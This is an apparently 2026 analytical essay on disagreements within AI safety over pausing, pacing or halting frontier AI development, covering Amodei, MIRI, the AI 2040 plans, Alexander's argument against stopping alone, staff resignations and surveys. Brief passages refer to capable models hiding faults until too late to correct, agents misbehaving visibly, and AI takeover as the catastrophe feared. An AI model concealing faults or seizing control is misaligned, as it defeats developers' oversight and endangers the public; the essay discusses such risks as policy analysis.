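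Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50, but after reading Part 2 he revised this to 85. He thinks the driver must stop. But braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a car at 50 needs less than a third of the distance it needs at 90, which could save a driver who can see a little way ahead. Whether slowing is enough therefore depends on how much warning developers would get. Häggström and MIRI expect almost none, while Amodei expects tests and close study of models to provide it.

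### What Amodei changed and what he kept

Amodei has changed his mind since 2023, when he thought extra time had little use. He still believes in what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers and so push rivals to adopt them. But he now argues that a single company that ignores safety could endanger the public, so the rules must be compulsory, as they are in aviation and medicine.

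He still holds the assumptions that separate him most from MIRI: that careful developers can make the risk very small, that lessons from present models will apply to stronger ones, and that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states. His reason for wanting more time, that there is so much to learn from today's models, also conflicts with MIRI's theory.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He would change his mind if Anthropic ceased to believe that AI can be built safely, but that condition is demanding. A company could lose all confidence in its current methods and still not meet it, since a safe method might exist that nobody had found. Soares and Yudkowsky also think that safe superintelligence is possible in principle, yet they want to stop. Amodei doesn't specify what evidence would change Anthropic's mind, or who besides Anthropic would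 judge it.

The gap between Amodei and MIRI has narrowed more on policy, because the five principles overlap with the domestic part of MIRI's off switch. They remain far apart on how long to wait, since Amodei hopes for a year or two and MIRI's draft treaty is designed to last for decades.

### What the companies have done since September

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if progress is unsatisfactory. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models. The company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work,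 with more than 100 others to follow, and has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

They will probably slow AI only slightly. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are seldom more than a few months apart, and the delay may well hurt Anthropic commercially. But its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. Lifland estimates from his model that postponing the training run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, it would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively.

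Anthropic's rivals have announced less. OpenAI's training pauses came in the summer, before Amodei's essay, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google, had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Releasing models is compatible with pacing if the companies have taken enough time over safety, but so far no outsider can confirm that they have.

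Anthropic's lobbying has attracted more criticism than its training schedule. In the autumn someone leaked a draft federal bill that the company had shared with congressional offices. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. It set no limit on the pace of AI development. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, explained that the ideas on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy. Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI says the draft is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported.

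Amodei now says he will make passing the five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong legislation. He proposes a simple test in which someone writes the bill Amodei describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it.

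## What a company or employee should do if no agreement comes

Many people on both sides would accept a stop that covered everyone. In January 2026 a Bloomberg interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country joined it. He answered "I think so", in an exchange reproduced in podcaster Liron Shapira's *Special Report*. The two sides disagree about what to do while no such stop exists. A company that fears its own product can keep building it, stop alone, or promise to stop if its rivals do, and its employees can stay or leave.

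### The plans in AI 2040

In *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, July 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and other forecasters compare five courses the American government could take, each labelled with a letter. The letters do not match those in Greenblatt's 2025 list of plans.

| Plan | What the United States does | Extra time before superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| D ("do nothing") | Lets its companies race, with AI doing more and more of the research | None |
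| C ("burn the lead") | Imposes modest safety rules but still races China | A few months |
| B | Follows Plan C and also holds China back, perhaps by sabotage | The lead, plus whatever sabotage adds |
| A | Agrees with China on a slowdown that each side can verify | About ten years |
| S ("shut it all down") | Agrees with China to stop | No fixed limit |

MIRI's halt is a version of Plan S, but the forecasters recommend Plan A. Under Plan A, the two countries would locate the world's AI chips, move them to data centres that both could inspect, and make AI research public so that companies in several countries would catch up with the frontier. They would then advance at the same rate under a shared, rising limit on capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts, keep it under heavy guard, and have vast numbers of copies work on alignment. Superintelligence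 would arrive around 2040, or later if alignment was still unsolved.

Kokotajlo's team also tries to prevent the surge that could follow a broken agreement. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he proposes that each country hold kill switches for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its new centres in Mongolia and China could build its new centres in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without bloodshed.

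In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of *AI 2040*, argues that the deal should not last much longer than a decade or two. Arms control treaties tend to collapse, as New START did after Russia invaded Ukraine. The team expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a country hiding the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage from them.

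The forecasters give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, so by their estimate the world will probably have to manage without it. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### The fallback and the lead it needs

Alexander reduces the five plans to two. His Plan A covers every attempt at a global pause, including Plan S, and his Plan C covers everything else. The letters have his meanings from here on. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, sums up the fallback in four steps:

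1. Companies that take alignment seriously race ahead and widen their lead over those that don't.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the leading companies agree to pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

A company's lead may be short. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), Kokotajlo asked about a hundred people, some 40% of them from frontier companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its research and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. They typically answered that it would be about three months ahead and would give up a third of that, or about one month. In case B of the worked cases, where a year of preparation removes 40% of the risk, one month removes about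 4%.

If all the leading American companies paused together, their nearest rivals would be Chinese, and Amodei says those rivals are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. At the case B rate, a pause of that length would remove 23% to 40% of the risk, and it might remove more if Bostrom is right that safety research speeds up once there is a nearly superintelligent system to study.

Kokotajlo thinks even a year would probably be too short. A capable model could hide a fault until it was too late to correct, and developers would probably have to stop and redo some of their work several times. He doubts that a decade would be enough if only humans did the research. *AI 2040* adds that even if the plan worked, a few people would control the only superintelligent AI. It accepts that choosing the lesser evil is generally right, but declines to campaign for a strategy with such a high risk of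 extinction or dictatorship.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

On 31 October 2026 Alexander published *Against SURA*. The initials stand for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", his name for the view that careful companies and countries should stop whether or not others do, and that careful employees should quit whatever their role. Mowshowitz, who disputes the essay, sets out its argument roughly as follows:

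- A global pause is the best outcome, and people should work for it. But it probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival lies in the fallback.
- The two plans need different things. A pause needs public alarm, informed politicians and technology for checking compliance. The fallback needs frontier companies that take alignment seriously.
- Stopping alone ruins the fallback, because it takes the careful people away from the frontier.
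- It gains little in return, and may even make a global pause less likely.
- It therefore makes sense only if some combination of other claims is true: that alignment is nearly hopeless under the fallback, that taking part in the race is morally forbidden, that racing uses up valuable time, or that resignations help bring about a pause.

Whether careful companies should stop without an agreement depends heavily on how likely alignment is to work, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would lead to a good outcome 85% of the time. An optimist thinks that without a pause, the outcome would be good 74% of the time if the careful companies kept working, and 60% of the time if they had stopped. For the optimist, stopping is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a pause from 10% to at least about 60%. A pessimist thinks the outcome without a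 pause would be good only 5% of the time, or 3% if the careful companies had stopped. For the pessimist, stopping is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a pause to at least about 12%.

Alexander is close to the optimist. He reached his 90% figure for a really good version of the fallback by reasoning that the risk in such a favourable world should be a little less than half his overall p(doom). Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that it was "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Alexander's reasoning makes the figure consistent with his other beliefs, but it isn't independent evidence that a few months would be enough.

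Mowshowitz accepts the first premise and calls it Alexander's strongest point. He mainly disputes inferring what happens when a few careful people leave from what would happen if all of them did. In his view, the fallback might well be worse if they all stopped, but one more resignation, or one company's pause, could improve the chances of both plans by making the danger harder to ignore. He also denies that many people hold the extreme position Alexander attacks.

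He is also less hopeful about the fallback, which relies on patching current methods until AI can take over alignment research. This might fail even if companies did it well, and he doubts they would. Even if they succeeded, he thinks their present plans for using the resulting AI could end in disaster.

### Is the fallback just another way of racing?

Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objects on moral grounds that Alexander's plan is nearly the same in practice as the openly nationalist case for American dominance in AI. Proponents of both believe that powerful AI is dangerous and that their side is the good one, so their side should build it first. Buterin appeals to a principle he learned from Alexander's earlier essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted likewise. Any developer that considers itself the careful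 one, including a Chinese developer that distrusts the Americans, could follow the same four steps, and if they all did, they would end up in a race.

Alexander replied that he would bargain first, preferably for a pause that includes governments and otherwise for one among the most careful companies. He accepts that the second might fail. But if bargaining fails, he doesn't think the next step is to press the better side to surrender. He compares this to demanding that Ukraine stop fighting because war is evil, or that one country give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He also notes that he votes for the Democrats as the lesser evil and stays on Twitter, though he wishes nobody used it.

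Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. In another, a country races to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction because a rival is secretly doing the same. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels or the rival country should reward those who joined the race in response, or punish them as well.

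The two sets of analogies differ on whether winning makes the winner safer. Ukraine would be safer if it won its war, but in Pace's nuclear example, the weapons endanger everyone no matter who owns them. Which case superintelligence more closely resembles depends on how much safer it would be in careful hands.

A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested an 80% chance of things going well if Anthropic builds the technology and 60% if anyone else does. On these figures, stopping alone looks like a bad bet, but staying in the race adds less than 20 points because another company may still get there first. With three equally placed companies, staying in gives an average chance of about 67%, seven points more than stopping. If the extra competition made everyone hurry and lowered the chance of a good outcome by seven points, the gain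 would disappear. Even without that effect, the gain would be negligible if Anthropic's figure were 61% instead of 80%. Someone close to MIRI's view of the techniques might see a similarly small difference between any two companies, though with far lower figures for both.

Mowshowitz grants that a person weighing harms and benefits may sometimes decide to do a somewhat evil thing, but he wants that person to admit it. He was particularly annoyed that Alexander compared building frontier models to using them, since one customer's subscription adds very little to the danger.

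### Racing, stopping alone and promising to stop

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander's argument fails against a limited pause that ends if rivals do not follow. In the version Irving defends, the company could halt only its frontier training runs or also halt small-scale capabilities research. It would define the pause by its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition, and offer to adapt the definition as others joined.

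An example with invented numbers shows what could be gained if two companies, one more careful than the other, both stopped. If both race, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 60%. If both stop for long enough to do serious alignment work, it is 90%. If only the careful company stops, it is 50%, because its rival reaches superintelligence first.

| What the careful company does | If the rival races regardless | If the rival would stop once others did |
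|---|---|---|
| Races | 60 | 60 |
| Stops alone, indefinitely | 50 | 90 |
| Promises to stop if the rival does | 60 | 90 |
| Stops alone for a few months, then reconsiders | 58 | 90 |

A careful company appears to lose nothing by promising to stop if its rivals do. The promise works as well as racing if a rival is determined to continue, and as well as stopping if the rival is willing to stop. In March 2026 protesters planned to ask the leading companies for this kind of promise. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, Alexander called the request reasonable but very unlikely to succeed.

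But the score of 90 in that row depends on one company stopping first. If each company has promised to stop once the other has stopped, both can race to the end without breaking their promises, and the score is 60. They could agree to stop on the same date, but that requires negotiation and some way to check compliance. If one company stops alone for a few months, a willing rival can respond by stopping too.

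Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the rival is to be willing. In the example, an indefinite unilateral pause beats racing if that chance is above 25%. A limited pause beats racing if the chance is above about 6%, because failure loses two points instead of ten. If a rival could use those few months to gain a permanent lead, the loss would be closer to ten points and the advantage of a limited pause would disappear.

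### Why the evidence matters

Irving also objects that conditional pauses require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about what rivals are doing and how they would respond. He thinks companies seldom act on such evidence, so a conditional pause is not necessarily easier to get than a simple one.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company is pausing. When Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run, a reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188* that in the autumn OpenAI withdrew what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures. A rival could have mistaken that for the start of a pause. A company's intentions can also be unclear. After Hassabis spoke in favour of a coordinated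 pause, one of Google DeepMind's policy leaders answered a post about coordinated slowing with a mocking image, and Shapira complained that nobody could now tell whether Hassabis spoke for the company.

Rivals may also cheat. The table assumes that companies care only about avoiding catastrophe, but a company that also wanted to profit from leading might secretly continue after the other stopped. Anthropic acknowledged in June that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, 2026), and suggested that companies might check on one another.

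Honest companies could still end a pause by mistake. Suppose two of them review the evidence every three months, and each has a 5% chance at each review of wrongly concluding that the other has restarted. Their pause would have a 44% chance of lasting two years. With five companies, the chance would be 13%.

Irving's limited pause postpones this difficulty rather than avoiding it, since the company must eventually decide whether its rivals have followed. A company making a conditional promise needs good evidence before it acts, whereas Irving's company has already stopped and can gather evidence during the pause. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would help in both cases. The White House accord on AI safety, which Mowshowitz describes as "morally binding", also allows companies to meet and agree on safety standards, though that permission may not extend to a joint stop.

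Lifland's advice that the United States pause first and then negotiate with China applies the same reasoning to countries. The possible gain is larger because only governments can make a pause cover everyone. But a government would find it harder to restart quickly and to see inside its rival's data centres.

### The resignations of September 2026

Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton left their jobs in September 2026. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which is close to the moral argument for stopping. The resignation also tested the practical claim that quitting raises awareness.

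The public response was quick. By 11 September so many people were new to the subject that Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who had recently left the UK AI Security Institute, published a welcome note for them, as Shapira recounts in an interview with her. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and on 20 September the New York Times printed a column by Ezra Klein calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

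It's hard to say how much of this Coxon caused, since the Hugging Face attack and the employees' letter came first and Amodei gave other reasons for his call. Mowshowitz, in *The Curve Bends You*, credits the attack, Coxon and surrounding events together with alarming employees and alerting the public and Washington. He takes it as obvious that quitting while raising the alarm works. The events of September suggest that it draws attention, but no company stopped frontier development in response.

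The effect of one famous resignation is also weak evidence about the effect of many. The fiftieth departure may not make the news, but it still takes another careful person out of the company. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that in October David Robinson also resigned and OpenAI fired three safety employees. If alarm grows more slowly than the loss of staff, Mowshowitz could be right about the first few people to leave and Alexander about a general exodus.

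Employees can also raise the alarm without leaving. While still working at Anthropic, Hubinger confirmed some of what Coxon had said, and his position there made the confirmation more newsworthy. But this requires employees who stay to be willing to speak, and they have more to lose by speaking than those who leave.

### Safety from second place

Some campaigners oppose working for safety inside a frontier company. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining Anthropic. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she said in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. Anthropic disagrees. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, argued on 29 September that "You can't do safety from second place".

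A careful company might want to be at the frontier for several reasons, and not all of them require it to lead. One is to study the most capable models, but its researchers only need access to models close to the best, which a company a few months behind would have. Outsiders can do some of this work too, as METR and Redwood showed when they investigated OpenAI's agents.

Amodei's main argument is that Anthropic can influence its rivals. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but points out that it can work for a company in second place or tied for first, which Amodei accepts. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's example encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence.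 A company far behind would probably attract fewer of the researchers the mechanism depends on, so Heck has a point about falling a long way back, though not about being second.

Unlike Amodei's argument about influence, Alexander's fallback requires careful companies to be in the lead, because otherwise they would have no time to work on alignment at the end. A person who accepts Amodei's argument can therefore still think Anthropic should run slightly behind, unless they also rely on Alexander's fallback.

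### Which assumptions support which choice

Whether a company should stop alone depends largely on whether the main danger is that the wrong people control superintelligence or that nobody does. If a careless company or an authoritarian state could control it and would abuse it, keeping a lead has value even when it doesn't speed up alignment. If nobody could control it, who builds it matters little. MIRI holds this view of current techniques, which implies that a company gives up almost nothing by stopping alone.

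People who expect AI to be controllable also have to say when the necessary alignment work could happen. Continuing to build is most reasonable for someone who thinks a few months with a nearly superintelligent model would solve most of the alignment problem, and that the leading company would spend those months on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts both assumptions. Someone who thinks the work needs years should put more effort into a global agreement, even if that somewhat weakens the fallback.

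Warnings matter most for a limited or conditional pause. If models misbehave visibly before they can overpower anyone, as OpenAI's agents did, rivals may become frightened at about the same time, and one company's pause could lead the others to pause too. But if the first clear sign of danger is the takeover itself, a company that waits until its rivals are willing to pause will wait too long.

An undecided employee has a stronger reason to leave a capabilities team than an alignment team. Alignment research would be useful both in the fallback and during a global pause, while capabilities work helps only in the fallback, and only if the company keeps its lead and uses it to improve safety.

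## Whether "existential risk" still names one position

Two alignment researchers at the same company could give the same p(doom), and one might resign while the other stayed. Whether they hold the same position depends on whether "existential risk" names a belief about what might happen, a programme of action, or a political coalition. The term still identifies a belief, at least well enough to distinguish worried people from sceptics. But the worried people share a programme only until someone has to decide whether to train the next model, and the political coalitions now forming don't follow the divide between them and the sceptics.

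### Whether a higher estimate means more support for a halt

If beliefs about risk decided policy, people with higher risk estimates would support a halt more strongly. Nobody seems to have asked a large group of AI researchers about both risk and a halt. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closest. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They also said when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The choices were never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible.

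These preferences correlated with views on the danger. People who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, while people who never wanted it gave 1.8. But Field did not ask for a p(doom) or mention a treaty, and the answers mainly separate sceptics from people who are worried. A supporter of MIRI's decades-long halt could choose "eventually, but not soon", and so could someone who wanted a few more years for safety work. Most of the safety researchers chose that answer, but there were very few of them, possibly only seven, judging by their average scores.

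In the wider sample, about 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% agreed with both. Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to think the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers, and the short passages Field gave people to read had no clear effect.

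AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, whom the company recruited through two online forums. They generally did not think the field was on track to solve alignment, and about two-thirds seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. MIRI and Amodei disagree about whether to pause or slow, but the survey combined both options in one question. Berg, one of the survey's authors, conceded that it could not show which option respondents wanted.

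The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 authors of AI papers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Just under 40% wanted slower development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) appears to describe the same survey and reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. If so, somewhat over a tenth wanted to stop, and many researchers who took the danger seriously did not. With so few respondents, each figure could easily be off by nine percentage points.

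People can also find a risk unacceptable while thinking it small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of American national security professionals, partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. Only 40% saw at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing ten million people by 2050, but 61% thought the chance of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth considered a risk below 5% too high.

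Among the best-known individuals, p(doom) is a poor guide to the policies they support. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, 20% for Yoshua Bengio, 10–25% for Amodei and 50% for Karnofsky. Hinton and Bengio have signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Amodei has not, though his range includes both of their estimates. Karnofsky, whose estimate is the highest of the four, works at Anthropic.

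The American public shows a similar gap. In a September 2026 poll for Politico, 63% of 2,064 adults saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, while 48% wanted to pause development (The Blaze's *Poll*, 2026). At least 15% therefore saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. Responses also depend on the alternatives offered. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), most of 1,007 likely voters chose rules for safe deployment over a ban or no rules. But when another firm described the Sanders and Casar bill, which would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence, 68% supported it (Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*).

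### Disagreement about a good outcome

Existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so what people count as a catastrophe depends partly on what future they hope for. People began arguing about this publicly in November 2026, when Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Critics call this view "handoverism".

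Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he held handoverism, in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes at length. He pointed out that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts that it does, but thinks people shouldn't give up self-government even if it did, and he applies the same argument to rule by AI. He treats letting AI do whole tasks, such as designing a cancer drug, as a separate question. He expects this to save many lives, but thinks the drawbacks may outweigh the benefits in some areas, and he would consider limits where it speeds up AI development too much or seriously disrupts jobs. Jan Leike also rejected handoverism.

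Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei has held this view consistently, but thinks nobody has a workable plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. He believes that every way of building it leads to humans handing over control or to something worse, and that the only alternative is not to build it.

If people freely gave power to an AI that then governed well, someone who mainly fears extinction could count that as a success. Christiano regards an AI takeover as the end of human self-determination even if nobody dies, and someone who shared that concern might also object to a voluntary handover. The two would want different things from a halt, because solving alignment would remove the first person's reason for it but perhaps not the second's.

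### Measures both sides support

The two sides have enough in common to work together on several measures, though they want them for different purposes.

| Measure | What MIRI wants from it | What the other side wants from it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders inside AI companies | Inspectors who can detect forbidden training and research | Evaluators who check safety promises and show that rivals are slowing down too |
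| Disclosure of training runs and incidents | A first step towards binding limits | Grounds for delaying or blocking particular models |
| Chip controls | A register of every large cluster in the world | For Amodei, keeping advanced chips from China; for Kokotajlo's team, mutual inspection |
| Research on verification | A halt that can last for decades | The means to slow down if that becomes necessary |

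The two positions differ most on chips. A Chinese official might accept a chip register that applied equally to China and the United States, but would have little reason to help enforce Amodei's export controls.

The shared programme doesn't cover whether a company may train its next model. MIRI would forbid the training, while Amodei would allow it if the model met the required safety conditions. They also disagree about whether careful people should work at frontier companies, although supporting a pause doesn't always mean opposing such jobs. In *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, about 30 LessWrong readers leaned towards a global pause now or soon but thought it acceptable to take a safety job at an AI company. The respondents were a small group of volunteers, so the poll doesn't show how common this combination of views is.

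Their third disagreement is over whether pacing is progress. Miotti of ControlAI says slowing down would do "nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". That is probably too strong, even on pessimistic assumptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% without a halt and 10% with one, and the chance of a halt at 10%. The overall risk is then 82%. If pacing lowered the risk without a halt to 87%, it would be worth supporting unless it cut the chance of a halt to less than about 6.5%. An optimist might put the risk at 20% without a halt, 10% with pacing and 5% with a halt, and would then find pacing worthwhile even if it eliminated any chance of a halt.

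Miotti's complaint therefore makes most sense as a political claim that a modest slowdown would satisfy politicians who might otherwise have supported a ban. A slowdown could also have the opposite effect, because a government that had put inspectors into AI companies would find a halt easier to enforce. In September 2026, company leaders called for pacing and over 70 British parliamentarians asked for a ban. The call for pacing plainly didn't prevent the call for a ban, but a few weeks are too short to show the longer-term effect.

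### One side's plan as the other's catastrophe

The best reason to speak of two positions is that each side's plan resembles the other's account of how catastrophe happens. MIRI expects iterative deployment to end with a model that has the wrong goals and is strong enough to take over. Amodei fears that careful developers will hold back while a careless company or an authoritarian state gets ahead, which a failed halt could bring about.

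A halt would lead to the catastrophe Amodei fears only if someone evaded it, and MIRI's draft treaty is mostly about preventing evasion. Better inspections could therefore reassure him about a halt. But MIRI expects Amodei's plan to kill everyone even if every company carries it out competently and in good faith, so better management at Anthropic would do little to ease MIRI's concerns.

Buterin connects this kind of conflict to the size of the group people are trying to serve. In his view, Bay Area thinkers have moved from seeking rules that a large coalition could accept to helping a small one win. He suggests that in most conflicts both sides have equally good reasons to think they are right, so a plan that depends on the right people winning is dangerous whoever adopts it. This concern applies to Amodei's wish to keep the democracies ahead, and to a lesser degree to MIRI's treaty, because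 only two governments would write its rules at first.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Defenders of a single label can answer that political movements often contain people with incompatible aims. The campaign against nuclear weapons included abolitionists, some of whom wanted their own country to disarm first, and arms controllers, who wanted smaller and safer arsenals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 serves both groups because it commits the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament but lets them keep their weapons in the meantime.

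Nuclear abolitionists and arms controllers could cooperate because their goals mostly required the same steps. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 today. Abolitionists could welcome each cut as a step towards zero, and arms controllers could welcome it for its own sake. Halving the speed of AI progress, by contrast, doesn't give people who want to halt it part of what they want, because development still moves towards superintelligence. The comparison works better for tools such as inspections, chip registers and hotlines, which are as useful for halting development as for slowing it.

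A second difference is that few arms controllers thought building more powerful bombs was the way to make bombs safe. Some weapons scientists argued that they needed nuclear tests to keep warheads safe, but arms controllers mostly rejected that as a reason to keep testing. In AI, the people who most resemble arms controllers include the heads of companies that build the technology, who say they need to build it to learn how to control it.

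The nuclear powers could also keep their weapons for decades without using them, which gave the two wings time to keep disagreeing. MIRI thinks the danger comes from building superintelligence at all, so one developer's decision could settle the argument for everyone. The comparison is stronger for people who expect superintelligence to remain under control, because they might expect governments to hold it in reserve, much as they hold nuclear weapons.

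In a LessWrong discussion in October 2025, a critic of MIRI used the same history to argue that Yudkowsky should propose something as practical as New START or the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published a month later partly meets this demand. It is closer to the Iran agreement, which allowed limited nuclear work under inspection but kept it well short of a bomb, than to New START, which capped the weapons that two countries already had. Neither agreement is an encouraging precedent for a halt lasting decades, because the United States left the Iran agreement after three years and New START has also collapsed.

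### Who signed the October 2025 statement

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its call for a prohibition (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*). The signers want to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists many of them. Besides Hinton and Bengio, they include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Signers from both wings of the nuclear movement include Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign behind the 2017 treaty banning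 nuclear weapons, and Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on arms control in Obama's White House.

The signers form a coalition, but existential risk is not what unites them. The institute's announcement also mentions lost jobs, civil liberties, dignity and national security. Even the signers most concerned with safety describe their aim in different ways. Bengio wants scientists to find out how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", while the actor Stephen Fry thinks humanity has no need of it. Russell describes the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. The institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause drew a similar mix of signers. In interviews for *Why They're Worried* (2023), experts who had signed that letter described worries ranging from present systems to the distant future.

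Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says he personally offered the 2025 statement to the chief executive of every U.S. frontier AI company, and none signed. Several of these executives had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Amodei later signed the employees' more limited letter of July 2026.

*AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues that Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Amodei had little reason to refuse, because Musk and Hassabis had said they would slow down if they could and Amodei had wished for more time. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026) doubts that the competition is as hard to stop as people say when four of the leading competitors call the technology a huge and imminent danger. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs (openparliament.ca) that the chief executives sincerely want something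 to end the race but wrongly think nothing can. To end it, Krueger would start with access to computer chips.

Amodei doubts that a halt is possible and also thinks it undesirable, so even a workable treaty might not persuade him. These arguments would be decisive if the leaders' only doubt were whether a halt is possible. Hassabis has said he would support a pause that included everyone, so his refusal to halt is harder to explain by principle alone.

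### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark thinks the 2025 statement usefully divides the safety community. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025), he puts people who want to race to superintelligence safely in Camp A and people who don't want to race at all in Camp B. He writes that people in Camp A typically see superintelligence as inevitable and want their own company or country to build it first. They also tend to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for new medicines. He acknowledges that a person's employer doesn't determine their camp, and says one person at a leading company told him that only fear for their career kept them from signing the statement.

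His supporters think the old label concealed a conflict. One argued on LessWrong that the label had grouped people who want to prevent superintelligence with people who want to build it. A reader of the post wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they no longer identified with effective altruism, the movement that funds much AI safety work, because most of its money and influence seemed to be in Camp A.

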